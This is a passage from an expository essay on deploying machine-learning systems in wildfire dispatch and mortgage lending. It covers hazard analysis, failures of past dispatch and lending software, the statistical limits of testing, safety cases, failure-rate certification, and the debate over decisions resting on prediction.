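Some evidence supports his worry about responsibility. In a 2026 experiment by Schelble and colleagues on ethically difficult decisions, people advised by an AI reported less stress and felt less responsible than people advised by a human. They also believed that the AI advisor performed worse. But the experiment compared an AI with a person, so it does not show that the word "teammate" made any difference. Researchers could test that directly by giving two groups the same system, calling it a tool for one group and a teammate for the other, and measuring who checks its output more carefully and who accepts blame for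 a mistake.

Defenders of teaming reply that they are describing how the work fits together, not claiming that machines have moral standing. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues discuss machines that "function less like tools and more like teammates", and they centre their design method on interdependence. Klein and colleagues compared a future machine team member to a young child or a novice, to whom people would not normally hand over responsibility. *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)* (2023) combines the two positions in a partnership where people lead and keep control of decisions.

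Treating a detector as a tool can also blur responsibility. People usually expect users to know their tools' limits, so a missed fire looks like the dispatcher's fault. But unlike a hammer, a detector can change its behaviour after an overnight update, and the dispatcher may not be able to see when it is broken. She can know its limits only if its developers tell her what they are and the agency gives her time to learn them.

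*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* treats the line between tool and teammate as unsettled, and doubts that research on purely human teams can settle it. It also argues for defining such teams carefully, partly to allocate moral responsibility and legal liability, because otherwise there can be outcomes for which nobody is answerable. Most of the design requirements are the same whether a system is called a tool or a teammate. A dispatcher, for example, needs to know that a camera has failed in either case. Shneiderman's objection matters most for the list of names that Horvitz and colleagues ask for. That list should state who sets the alert threshold, who may mute a camera and who reviews the missed fires, and everyone on it has to be a person, though courts may divide the legal blame differently.

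## The view that the system must be proven safe before use

Even a good team misses a fire when the detector and the analyst make the same mistake. Safety engineers in aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems assume that any part can fail, including the people. They ask developers to show before launch that no single failure will cause a serious loss.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) applies this approach to software that learns from data. Its expert committee compares a vision model's 97% accuracy on benchmark images with the one-in-a-billion error rate that engineers commonly expect of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the model was published in 2019 and its errors are counted per image, while aviation engineers count dangerous failures per hour. But the gap is so wide that the committee does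 not expect existing machine-learning methods alone to close it. It wants engineers to treat the model as an unreliable part and design the rest of the system to stay safe when the model is wrong. New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, is more pessimistic and expects the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work to keep limiting the technology's economic impact.

The committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society accepts in that setting, so a safe system can still carry some risk. The committee counts only physical harm to people, property and the environment, so its definition covers fire dispatch but not credit. Lenders can still use many of the methods.

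### Designing around the model's mistakes

Kaestner and Vasilescu teach several of these methods in *Planning for Mistakes* (2025), a lecture for software engineers at Carnegie Mellon. In a doer-checker design, a complicated model proposes an action and a much simpler program checks it against rules that people can verify. If a dispatch model proposed one engine for smoke beside a housing estate, the checker could raise the response to the three engines in the agency's pre-season plan. It could do this without determining whether or why the model was wrong.

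Another method is to automate only reversible actions. A lender could let software approve applications but send every proposed denial to an underwriter, and let applicants appeal before the house goes to another buyer. This protects applicants against wrongful denials but does not prevent bad approvals, which are hard to undo once the lender has paid out the loan.

Engineers also use redundancy, meaning a second part that does the same job. Suppose two smoke detectors each miss 10% of fires. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 1% of fires. But suppose one fire in ten starts in fog, and each detector misses 82% of those fires and 2% of the others. Each still misses 10% overall, but they both miss about 6.8%, nearly seven times as many as if their mistakes were independent. Kaestner and Vasilescu warn that software and models are rarely independent. A satellite heat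 sensor or a telephone line for the public would add more protection than a second camera model trained on the same images.

### A hazard analysis of a dispatch system

Engineers need to know what they are protecting against before they choose protections. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for identifying these dangers called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. The example below applies them to an invented system in which software detects smoke and recommends which fire engines to send, and a dispatcher accepts or changes the recommendation.

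#### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. That definition would let a lender include a wrongful denial, although nobody is physically hurt. For the dispatch system, the agency might list:

- L-1: people die or suffer injuries.
- L-2: homes burn.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions:

- H-1: a fire near people burns without an adequate response (L-1, L-2).
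- H-2: a district has no engine within reach on a day of high fire danger (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: crews approach a fire without knowing where it is (L-1).

"A camera fails" does not belong on this list because it is only one possible cause of H-1. Analysts who start with component failures tend to overlook accidents in which no component fails. The handbook advises listing no more than seven to ten hazards, then turning each into a constraint. H-1 becomes "every fire near people must receive an adequate response". A further constraint is that if such a fire does not receive an adequate response, the agency must find out and send help.

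#### The control structure

Next, the analyst diagrams who directs whom and what information comes back. The dispatcher directs the engines and receives radio reports, vehicle positions and camera alerts. She uses these to work out where the fires and engines are, and the software keeps a similar record in its database. Either her understanding or the record can be wrong. For example, the screen may still show an engine at the station it left twenty minutes ago, and a sensible instruction based on that position would then cause a delay.

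#### Unsafe actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways: nobody takes it when it is needed, somebody takes it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, shows how each unsafe action leads directly to a requirement. For the action "assign an engine", the analysis might produce:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Hazard | Requirement |
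|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software assigns no engine to smoke beside occupied houses because it mistakes the smoke for dust | H-1 | Only a person may close an alert near occupied houses |
| Harmful | The software assigns a high-danger district's last engine to a doubtful report | H-2 | The screen names any district that a move would leave uncovered, and the dispatcher must confirm |
| Wrong time or order | An overloaded server delays the recommendation by ten minutes | H-1 | If no recommendation arrives within 60 seconds, the dispatcher uses the pre-season plan |
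| Too short or too long | The software releases an engine at dusk because the camera can no longer see smoke | H-1 | Only the officer at the fire may release an engine |

The right choice in every row depends on the context. For example, assigning the district's last engine would be right if the reported fire were beside a school.

#### Causes, and the requirements they add

In the last step, analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct instruction could fail to reach anyone. The radio link may be down, or a crew may not hear the call. This leads to requirements for the whole system, such as:

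- **Manual fallback.** Dispatchers keep a current paper plan and practise with it every month, including on a busy simulated day.
- **Degraded modes.** If vehicle positions are more than five minutes old, the software stops recommending particular engines and shows only the fire's location and the planned response. If the detector fails, staff watch the cameras in the highest-risk districts.
- **Logging.** The system records each image, the model's output, the software version, the recommendation, what the dispatcher did and when the engine left.

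STPA is deliberately a worst-case method. It does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and it keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail too. Kaestner and Vasilescu describe hazard analysis as essentially structured brainstorming and note that engineers can mitigate only the risks they know about. If nobody with dispatch experience takes part, the analysis will probably miss the officer's radio dead spot behind the ridge.

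### Three failures of ordinary software

The following failures are relevant to AI systems, although none involved machine learning. Problems in the parts around the software, such as its data, defaults and backups, did as much harm as any wrong calculation, and AI systems have these parts too.

#### London's ambulances, 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched to a computer system that chose which ambulance to send. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* described calls that disappeared, several ambulances arriving at one incident, and others taking hours to arrive.

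South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that the computer had not failed in a technical sense on the first two days and that, overall, "the system did what it had been designed to do." But its design required almost perfect information about each ambulance's location and availability. When that information was wrong, the software produced more exception messages for staff to handle. Patients waited longer and rang again, and staff could not always identify the duplicate calls. Neither day was exceptionally busy for emergencies, and most of the increase in demand came from these extra calls.

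Managers had launched the whole system at once, relied entirely on it to choose ambulances, and moved control-room staff to unfamiliar positions without paper backup. On 4 November, a minor programming error crashed the system. The backup computer did not take over because nobody had adequately tested the automatic switch to it.

Accounts conflict on whether the delays caused deaths. *Safety failure*, an account on the University of Cambridge's computer science website, reports that about 20 people are believed to have died. The inquiry stated that no coroner's court had concluded that an ambulance's late arrival caused a death. This does not establish that the delays caused no deaths, but it leaves the figure of 20 unconfirmed.

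A fire agency can test for the same weakness before launch. In a simulation, it can remove or falsify 10% of vehicle positions, then 20%, then 30%, and see when delays start to cause further delays. It also has to test its fallback at full load, because even an agency with better planning still needs one. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes extensive, multi-layered contingency plans, but the service's dispatch system had just failed again.

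#### Wells Fargo's loan modifications, 2010–2018

A loan modification changes the terms of a mortgage, for instance by reducing the payments, so that a borrower in difficulty can keep the home. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified. The bank said the software miscalculated the attorneys' fees included in that test, according to Retail Banker International. The error overstated the fees, according to Fortune's (2018) report on the bank's November 2018 securities filing. Between March 2010 and April 2018, the bank denied or failed to offer modifications to about 870 customers who should have qualified, and about 545 of them lost their homes to foreclosure. Some might have defaulted again even with a modification, so the errors may have caused fewer foreclosures than that.

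The bank had found one error and corrected it in October 2015. According to WFAE (2018), a wider internal review later found a related miscalculation, which raised the count of affected customers from 625 to 870. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) concluded that the bank had wrongly denied modifications to qualified borrowers, and a law firm's summary, The WBK Firm's *CFPB Closes 2022 with $3.7 Billion Consent Order Against National Bank*, gives the number of affected mortgage accounts as 3,200. That figure covers incorrect outcomes from a broader set of technical and control failures, so it is not an update of the 870.

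Citing the order, NAFCU, a credit union trade association, reports that the bank identified a calculation error in 2013, decided that it did not harm borrowers' chances of a modification, and reversed that conclusion only in March 2018. A borrower cannot tell a wrongful denial caused by faulty software from a correct one, and has no way to check the fee.

The bank could have discovered such errors by recalculating a random sample of denials from the original invoices. If 1% of denials were wrong, a sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The check has to start from the invoices because rerunning the faulty formula would repeat the error.

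#### Los Angeles County's evacuation alert, 2025

On 9 January 2025, with several large fires burning around Los Angeles, county officials issued an evacuation warning for a small area near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to phones throughout the county of nearly 10 million people. According to a report Representative Robert Garcia published that May, staff had saved the correct area, but it did not reach the federal alerting system, possibly because of a network disruption. The vendor's software did not warn them that the area was missing.

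The missing boundary turned a local warning into a countywide one. A simple checker could have compared the population of the intended area with the number of people about to receive the message, and required confirmation when the second was a thousand times larger. The prompt should appear within seconds and allow an override, since blocking a message outright would be dangerous if the fire did threaten the whole county. A false warning on that scale also makes people less likely to believe the next real one.

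### How much testing can prove

Testing can show that failures are rare only in proportion to the number of cases tested. Let *p* be the true failure rate, and suppose that the system passes *n* independent cases without a failure. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

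This is often called the rule of three. The table applies it to the 3,600 fires that ALERTCalifornia's cameras reported to Cal Fire in 2025, assuming the number stays the same.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 3,600 fires a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8.3 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 833 years |

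A failure here means the whole system, including cameras, software and staff, leaves a fire without a response for an agreed time. A detector that misses 5% of fires would not get through the first month. One failure in 30,000 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300. To bring it back to 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 17,400 more cases without a failure, which would take nearly five years.

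Even these figures are optimistic, because fires that start in the same windstorm are not independent tests, and each significant software update produces a somewhat different system. An agency that changed its detector twice a year would collect only 1,800 fires per version, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 600. Replaying footage of old fires speeds up testing, provided the developers did not train the model on it, but it tests only the detector and not the people who respond to its alerts.

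Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if the only evidence for a program is that it has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about 50%. A wildfire dispatch system that had run for eight years without failing would therefore have about an even chance of doing so for another eight. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design.

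In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected relying on several separately written programs to check each other, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which would also take impractically long.

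To get aircraft software approved, engineers combine testing with written specifications, inspection and a record that traces each requirement to the code. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under the main aviation standard. That finding depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software largely followed its specification, but the specification was dangerous.

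A learned model doesn't even have a specification. The National Academies committee explains that a set of training examples takes its place. Nobody can inspect a large neural network's internal numbers and find the part that handles fog.

A large mortgage lender may process 30,000 applications in weeks, but it often cannot tell whether it decided a case correctly, because defaults are slow to appear and it sees repayment only on the loans it approved. Testing can give the lender strong evidence that its software follows the lender's rules, which Wells Fargo's software failed to do. Testing gives much weaker evidence that the applicants the lender rejected would have defaulted.

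### From the test to the first fire season

#### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new system handles live cases while every decision still comes from the old process. An agency could run a new detector for a whole fire season, record what it would have reported, and compare its alerts with the fires that callers and crews found. No resident depends on the detector during the trial. However, shadow running cannot show how dispatchers will behave once they rely on the system, or how a fire would have developed if they had followed its advice.

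During shadow running, a lender eventually learns whether the applicants approved by the old process repaid, including those the new model would have refused. It usually learns nothing about whether applicants the new model would have approved would have repaid if the old process refused them.

The London inquiry criticised the decision to launch everything in one phase and recommended introducing any future system step by step. A fire agency might start with one district, keep the old process running beside the new one, and expand only when the system meets conditions the agency wrote down beforehand. It should also write down what would make it withdraw the system, because managers who have announced a launch date find it hard to stop. The first district needs enough fires to test the system, since a clean record from a quiet coastal district in winter would be very weak evidence of safety.

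#### When conditions change

A model can pass every test and later become less reliable because the world has changed. In wildfire detection, new cameras may produce sharper images, a drought may alter the colour of the hills, or a new quarry may fill a valley with dust. A lending model may have learned from borrowers with steady salaries, while a growing share of new applicants earn money through apps.

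Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports on a webinar about the National Academies study. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the study's committee, said there that learning systems tend to fail when they meet something new. The committee's remedy is an "outer loop" in which the system detects an unfamiliar input and acts cautiously. Engineers then identify the input, collect more examples, retrain the model and test it again.

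Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect. Comparing a new image with the training images pixel by pixel doesn't work, because even two ordinary pictures of the same hill differ in millions of details. Engineers can compare the features that the network extracts, such as edges and textures, and flag an image whose features lie far from any in the training set. But a network trained only on daytime pictures may never have learned the features that distinguish a fire's glow from a car's headlights. The committee acknowledges that novelty detection depends on the training data varying in all the important ways, and that engineers cannot check whether it does before launch.

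The flags also produce false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of images would add about 1,700 alerts a day to the earlier network of 1,200 cameras. It would be more practical to flag a camera when, for example, a fifth of its images over ten minutes look unfamiliar, and then show the dispatcher that coverage in the district is reduced.

#### How quickly monitoring notices

Suppose a detector normally misses 5% of fires, 70 fires start in its area each week, and the agency investigates whenever the detector misses eight or more in a week. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once a year. If a change in conditions doubled the miss rate to 10%, the chance of an investigation would rise to about 40% each week, so the agency would notice after two and a half weeks on average. By then the detector would have missed about 17 fires instead of nine. A lower threshold would catch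 the change sooner but trigger more needless investigations.

A lender that waits for defaults will notice a change years too late. It can watch earlier signs, such as the share of applications with unusual income, the share the model refuses, and how often underwriters overrule it. These signs can show that the model is now assessing a different population or that underwriters have started to disagree with it, but they cannot show that the model is wrong.

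The committee also wants an independent body to study incidents and near misses, and developers to fix the causes in systems already in use. If a detector misses a fire and a passing driver reports it ten minutes later, there may be no injuries, but the log records a fault that could kill people if nobody is driving past the next fire.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings this material together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim that somebody could prove wrong. For the invented dispatch system, the top claim might be that in a named district, the system leaves no more fires without a timely response than the present process does. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence:

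| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds smoke in this district | Results on local fires that the developers did not use for training | The test contains few fires at night or in fog |
| Staff notice when the detector stops working | Drills in which engineers disconnect cameras without warning | Staff knew when the drill would take place |
| Dispatchers can work without the software | A full-load exercise with the paper plan | The exercise took place on a quiet day with extra staff |
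| The agency will notice a decline | Records of missed fires, with a written limit for action | Nobody adds fires that callers reported |

The third column matters because the people who write a safety case usually want approval and can easily collect only favourable evidence. An independent reviewer should try to fill that column and have the power to delay the launch. The case also needs to be reviewed again if the agency moves the detector to another district or replaces the model, because the old evidence may no longer support the claim.

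A good safety case justifies relying on a particular system in a particular place. The National Academies committee goes no further than that, and its members explicitly decline in their report to advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

### Certifying a failure rate

Regulations increasingly require evidence of safety, but Levy and Perl point out that no major framework states how often a high-risk system may fail. In April 2026, they proposed a two-stage certification process. In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variations that the certificate covers. In the second, statistical tools estimate the failure rate from the model's outputs alone. The developer gets the certificate only if the upper limit of that estimate does not exceed δ.

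For a smoke detector, the tools would take an image that the detector classifies correctly and make many copies with small changes, such as glare or sensor noise. For each copy, they would record the highest confidence that the detector gives to any wrong answer. They would then check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if not, try to transform them so that they do. The fitted curve then gives the probability of a wrong answer. The tools would average these probabilities over many images and add a margin for sampling error.

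The curve lets the tools estimate failures too rare to appear among the copies. It is also the method's weakest point, because a curve can fit a thousand ordinary scores well and still be wrong about the one case in a million that matters. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed. They cite a test on a language model, with random typing errors, in which the method estimated 94.44% robustness and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That is close enough for most purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate in their example of a car's emergency brakes.

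Another difficulty is the margin for sampling error, which Levy and Perl calculate with Hoeffding's inequality. A margin of *t* requires about ln(1/α) / (2*t*²) images, where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need at least 150 million images, compared with 30,000 clean cases under the rule of three. For one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need 2.3 quintillion. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is conservative, and a less conservative formula would greatly reduce these numbers. As proposed, though, the method could not produce the certificate in their own example.

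The certificate would also cover less than its name suggests, because the tools start from images that the model already classifies correctly and measure whether small changes make it misclassify them. A detector that missed one fire in ten outright could still score well. In lending, a certificate could show that rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred dollars would not change the decision, but not that the decision was right. Levy and Perl exclude fairness, explanation and unfamiliar inputs from the certificate's scope.

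#### Who agreed to the number?

A more basic objection is that the public has not agreed on an acceptable failure rate for credit or dispatch. Experts settled on aviation's figure after decades of deliberation. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a failure, but people disagree about whether refusing an applicant with a 12% risk of default is one. A single number would also hide the tradeoff between wrongful denials and bad approvals, or between false alarms and missed fires, so an authority would have to set a separate limit for each type of error.

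Levy and Perl accept that society has no consensus on failure rates for emergency response, and no accident record to derive one from. They reply that the first stage exists to create that consensus in public, and compare it to a speed limit, which allows some deaths in return for mobility. Every system in use already has a failure rate, and without a public decision, its developer or buyer chooses that rate silently.

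That is a good argument for having the debate, but it does not show that the result will be fair. Most people who face the risks of a speed limit also benefit from faster travel, but an applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses gets nothing from the loans it makes to others. The people most exposed to errors would need real influence over the number, and Levy and Perl leave regulators to design that process.

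A fire agency could start by requiring a new system to miss no more fires than the current process does. It could test this through shadow running, without national agreement on the ideal miss rate, but this relative standard would also preserve whatever failures residents tolerate now. A lender cannot set an equivalent standard for wrongful denials because nobody knows how many its current process makes. It can only commit to limits on failures it can count, such as refusals that break its own rules.

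## The view that some decisions should not rest on prediction

With scorecards, human-machine teams and safety cases, the decision still rests mainly on a prediction. Some researchers want to remove that prediction, at least when it concerns what a person will do. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue this most fully in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome, then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum test score, or trains a model to copy its admissions officers' past choices.

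"Against Predictive Optimization" draws on 387 reports, articles and web pages to identify 47 possible examples of systems that make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them, and studies eight with serious consequences. One is Upstart, a lending platform that claims to fully automate 73% of its loans. The paper argues that the same seven flaws recur across the eight and that better engineering cannot easily remove them.

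### Seven flaws, in a loan and in a fire

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A lender's model estimates the chance of default from past loans, but the terms of the new loan also affect that chance. Charging a risky applicant 8% interest instead of 6% on a 30-year loan of $300,000 adds about $400 to her monthly payment, which makes default more likely. The lender needs to know which loan, if any, she could repay. Similarly, a forecast that a fire will grow large doesn't show where an engine would help most, because some fires would grow large whatever a fire agency sent.

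Developers also predict something measurable instead of what they care about. Any model of repayment needs a cut-off date, so it counts a borrower who catches up a week later the same as one who never pays. The problem is milder in smoke detection. The agency cares about fires that need a response, and a detector also picks up smoke from planned burns. But a dispatcher can look up a planned burn in a minute.

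Training data rarely matches the people or places that a system later assesses. Lenders, for example, have no repayment records for applicants they refused. Past treatment can also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that rated asthma patients as less likely to need readmission, because hospitals had often given them better treatment in intensive care. A model of fire growth could similarly rate fires beside towns as harmless if agencies had always responded most heavily to those fires.

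Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. A model with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Upstart warns that its models may not predict repayment accurately in a bad economy. Forecasts of fire spread are more reliable because physical processes are more regular than people's lives, though these forecasts still depend on the wind.

Errors also affect some groups and places more than others. If two groups default at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect model cannot wrongly flag the same share of good borrowers in both. Adjusting the software does not remove the reasons the default rates differ. By contrast, if a camera network misses more fires in a foggy valley, the agency can put another camera on a lower ridge.

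Proper appeals use up the savings expected from automation. Upstart uses more than 1,600 data points about each customer. A refused applicant gets a notice of reasons and can correct her documents, but she cannot inspect the model. If half of the 114 applicants refused in the earlier example appealed, and each appeal took four hours, the lender would spend 228 hours for every 1,000 applications. A resident can contest a missed fire much more simply, by phoning to report it.

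Finally, people adapt to whatever a system measures. Applicants can raise their credit scores by taking out store cards they don't need, which doesn't make them more able to repay and favours those who know the trick. In wildfire dispatch, a district commander might overstate the number of homes at risk if she knew that the software ranked fires by that number.

The evidence is thinner for lending than for criminal justice. For Upstart, Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as concrete for only one flaw, the limits to prediction, and as partial or circumstantial for the other six. They attribute such gaps to companies' secrecy and a shortage of research. They chose the eight cases for their severity and reach, so the sample cannot show how common the flaws are elsewhere.

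### From flaws to legitimacy

Wang and colleagues set a minimum condition for legitimacy without adopting a particular theory of legitimate power. A system must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers claim, because the public accepted such systems because of those claims. They argue that the seven flaws together defeat all three claims, so they consider predictive optimization illegitimate by default. A developer who wants to use it must first explain how the particular system avoids each flaw, and they supply 27 questions for that purpose. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they put the conclusion less strongly, writing that these concerns cause the practice to "fail on its own terms".

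On this view, the presumption against predictive systems is easier to overcome when a private firm makes the decision, when people can go elsewhere, when little is at stake, or when the system hands out an opportunity instead of a burden. A mortgage lender is usually private and offers an opportunity, but the stakes are high, and the next lender may use the same underwriting software.

### A borrower's future and a fire that already exists

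Wang and colleagues exclude traffic forecasts and predictive policing that directs patrols to areas from their definition, because neither involves a decision about an individual. Smoke detection is further outside the definition, since it neither concerns an individual nor predicts the future.

The argument against resting decisions on prediction applies more strongly to mortgage approval than to wildfire dispatch. A dispatcher can check an alert within minutes, but a lender can't check today whether an applicant will default in three years. Refusing or repricing a loan also changes the applicant's future, whereas raising an alert doesn't affect whether a fire is already burning. Dispatch doesn't involve judging anyone's conduct, so a false alarm wastes a trip but nobody is treated as a bad risk.

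Other parts of wildfire response are closer to lending. An agency that uses forecasts of fire spread to allocate its fire engines is deciding which households to protect first. If the agency also predicted which residents would refuse to evacuate, and sent them less help, this practice would meet the full definition.

A physical target does not guarantee a good system either. Epic, a healthcare technology company, sold hospitals a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts that outside researchers found the system missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

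### What could replace the prediction

One alternative is to publish eligibility rules that people can check. Wang and colleagues give the example of the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which officials allocated by category. Health workers went near the front partly in return for the danger they had faced, a reason that would not count in a ranking by risk of death. People could debate the order and see when their turn would come. A lender could similarly promise a loan to anyone with a 10% down payment, no missed housing payment in two years and debts below 40% of income. The dispatch plan that agencies write before the fire season already works this way.

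Published rules have their own faults, including the same sharp cutoffs as a scorecard. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge research by Johnson and Zhang, which found that interest groups can get favoured categories added and that agencies rarely test whether the rules achieve anything. Prediction can help officials set the rules without deciding individual cases. For example, officials gave vaccines to older people first because age strongly predicted death.

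The critics suggest allocating scarce goods by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This might suit a subsidised home-loan scheme with a fixed budget, but it would be a bad way to dispatch fire engines, because dispatchers can often tell which of two fires is more dangerous.

A lender could also return the decision to underwriters and let a second underwriter hear appeals. The applicant would need the reasons for the decision, a copy of the data, and an answer to the appeal before the seller found another buyer.

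Another approach is to reduce the cost of errors, so that less depends on the prediction. Of the 114 flagged applicants, 16 would default and 98 would repay. Suppose the lender phoned borrowers after their first missed payment and offered temporarily lower payments, and this cut its average loss on a default from $60,000 to $30,000. Refusing the 114 would then avoid $480,000 in losses but give up $588,000 in gains, so the lender would do better to approve everyone than to follow the model.

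Quick reconsideration reduces the cost of a wrongful denial in the same way. A smaller first commitment is harder to arrange for a house purchase, but a lender can try reduced payments for three months before permanently changing a struggling borrower's loan. In dispatch, an agency can send one engine immediately and hold the rest ready, or recall crews once somebody has checked the smoke. If early recall halved the cost of a wasted trip to $1,000, the simple threshold for sending an engine would fall from 0.4% to 0.2%.

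### The case for the formula

Opponents reply that human judgement has a poor record too. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men seeking parole in Illinois 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how Burgess used the records of 1,000 men to compare the total scores with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists.

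| | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The score also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing experts with statistical rules in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that a rule would do at least as well as an expert with the same information. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Recht's breakdown of their 136 comparisons, the formula won by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the expert clearly won in under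 6%.

Recht thinks the result follows almost automatically from how researchers score forecasts. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and eight of them will default. If *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, a common penalty is (*p* − *y*)², averaged over everyone. A formula that forecasts 8% for all 100 scores 0.0736, the lowest average possible with a single forecast. An underwriter who forecasts 2% for half of them and 14% for the rest, on a baseless hunch, scores 0.0772. She can beat the formula only if she knows something that isn't in the file.

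An expert sometimes knows something relevant that a statistical table leaves out. Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl proposed counting how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right, and ignoring her if they do worse than the table's predictions. A lender can do this only for exceptions that led to a loan, because it can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

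According to Recht, the formula's advantage also depends on a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. Staff who defer to statistical rules for years can lose their own skill.

Wang and colleagues accept that human discretion can also be biased and erratic. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, cites Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. It also reports that stricter judges do not concentrate on high-risk defendants. But people sometimes match the algorithms, and whether replacing every judge's decision with an algorithm's would be an improvement depends on how one weighs the different kinds of error.

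### Faster mortgages

Delay harms people too, since a buyer who waits too long for a loan can lose the house. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) found that US lenders offering fully online applications processed mortgages 20% faster than other lenders, without higher default rates.

In their 2018 working paper, Fuster and colleagues estimated that online lenders processed mortgage applications about ten days faster than other lenders. When applications nationwide doubled, processing times rose by 7.5 days at online lenders and 13.5 days at others. To check for careless lending, the researchers examined loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the riskiest part of the market at the time. Online lenders' default rate on these loans was about 25% lower, even after adjusting for credit scores, down payments and other differences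 between loans.

This is good evidence for automating paperwork but weaker evidence for automating judgement. The online lenders still employed human underwriters, and they worked largely by collecting records electronically and checking them against databases. Default rates also leave out applicants whom lenders wrongly refused. Fuster and colleagues warn that a less personal process could reduce credit for unusual applicants, and they found little evidence that it helped people who otherwise struggled to borrow. The data ends in 2017 and predates many of the tools that lenders now use.

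### Should responders' cues go into the model?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, published by *Crisis Response*, against relying on people to correct a system at the last moment in an emergency. He considers such corrections too slow, too inconsistent and prone to the biases that the system was meant to reduce. In his example, officers searching for a suspicious white van pick out the right one by its route, timing and driving. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide officers, engineers should build them into the model. He would have people set the goals and limits beforehand and watch the results.

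Dispatchers may trust an alert more when two cameras show the plume and the wind is blowing away from the quarry. Engineers can add both cues to the model, which will then apply them at any hour. But a caller's remark that her neighbour cannot walk is closer to Meehl's broken leg. Santoro's argument covers only the systematic cues, and he supports it with hypothetical cases instead of measurements. He agrees with the critics of prediction that choosing between competing aims is a matter of public policy and should happen before anyone switches the system on.

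### Compared with what?

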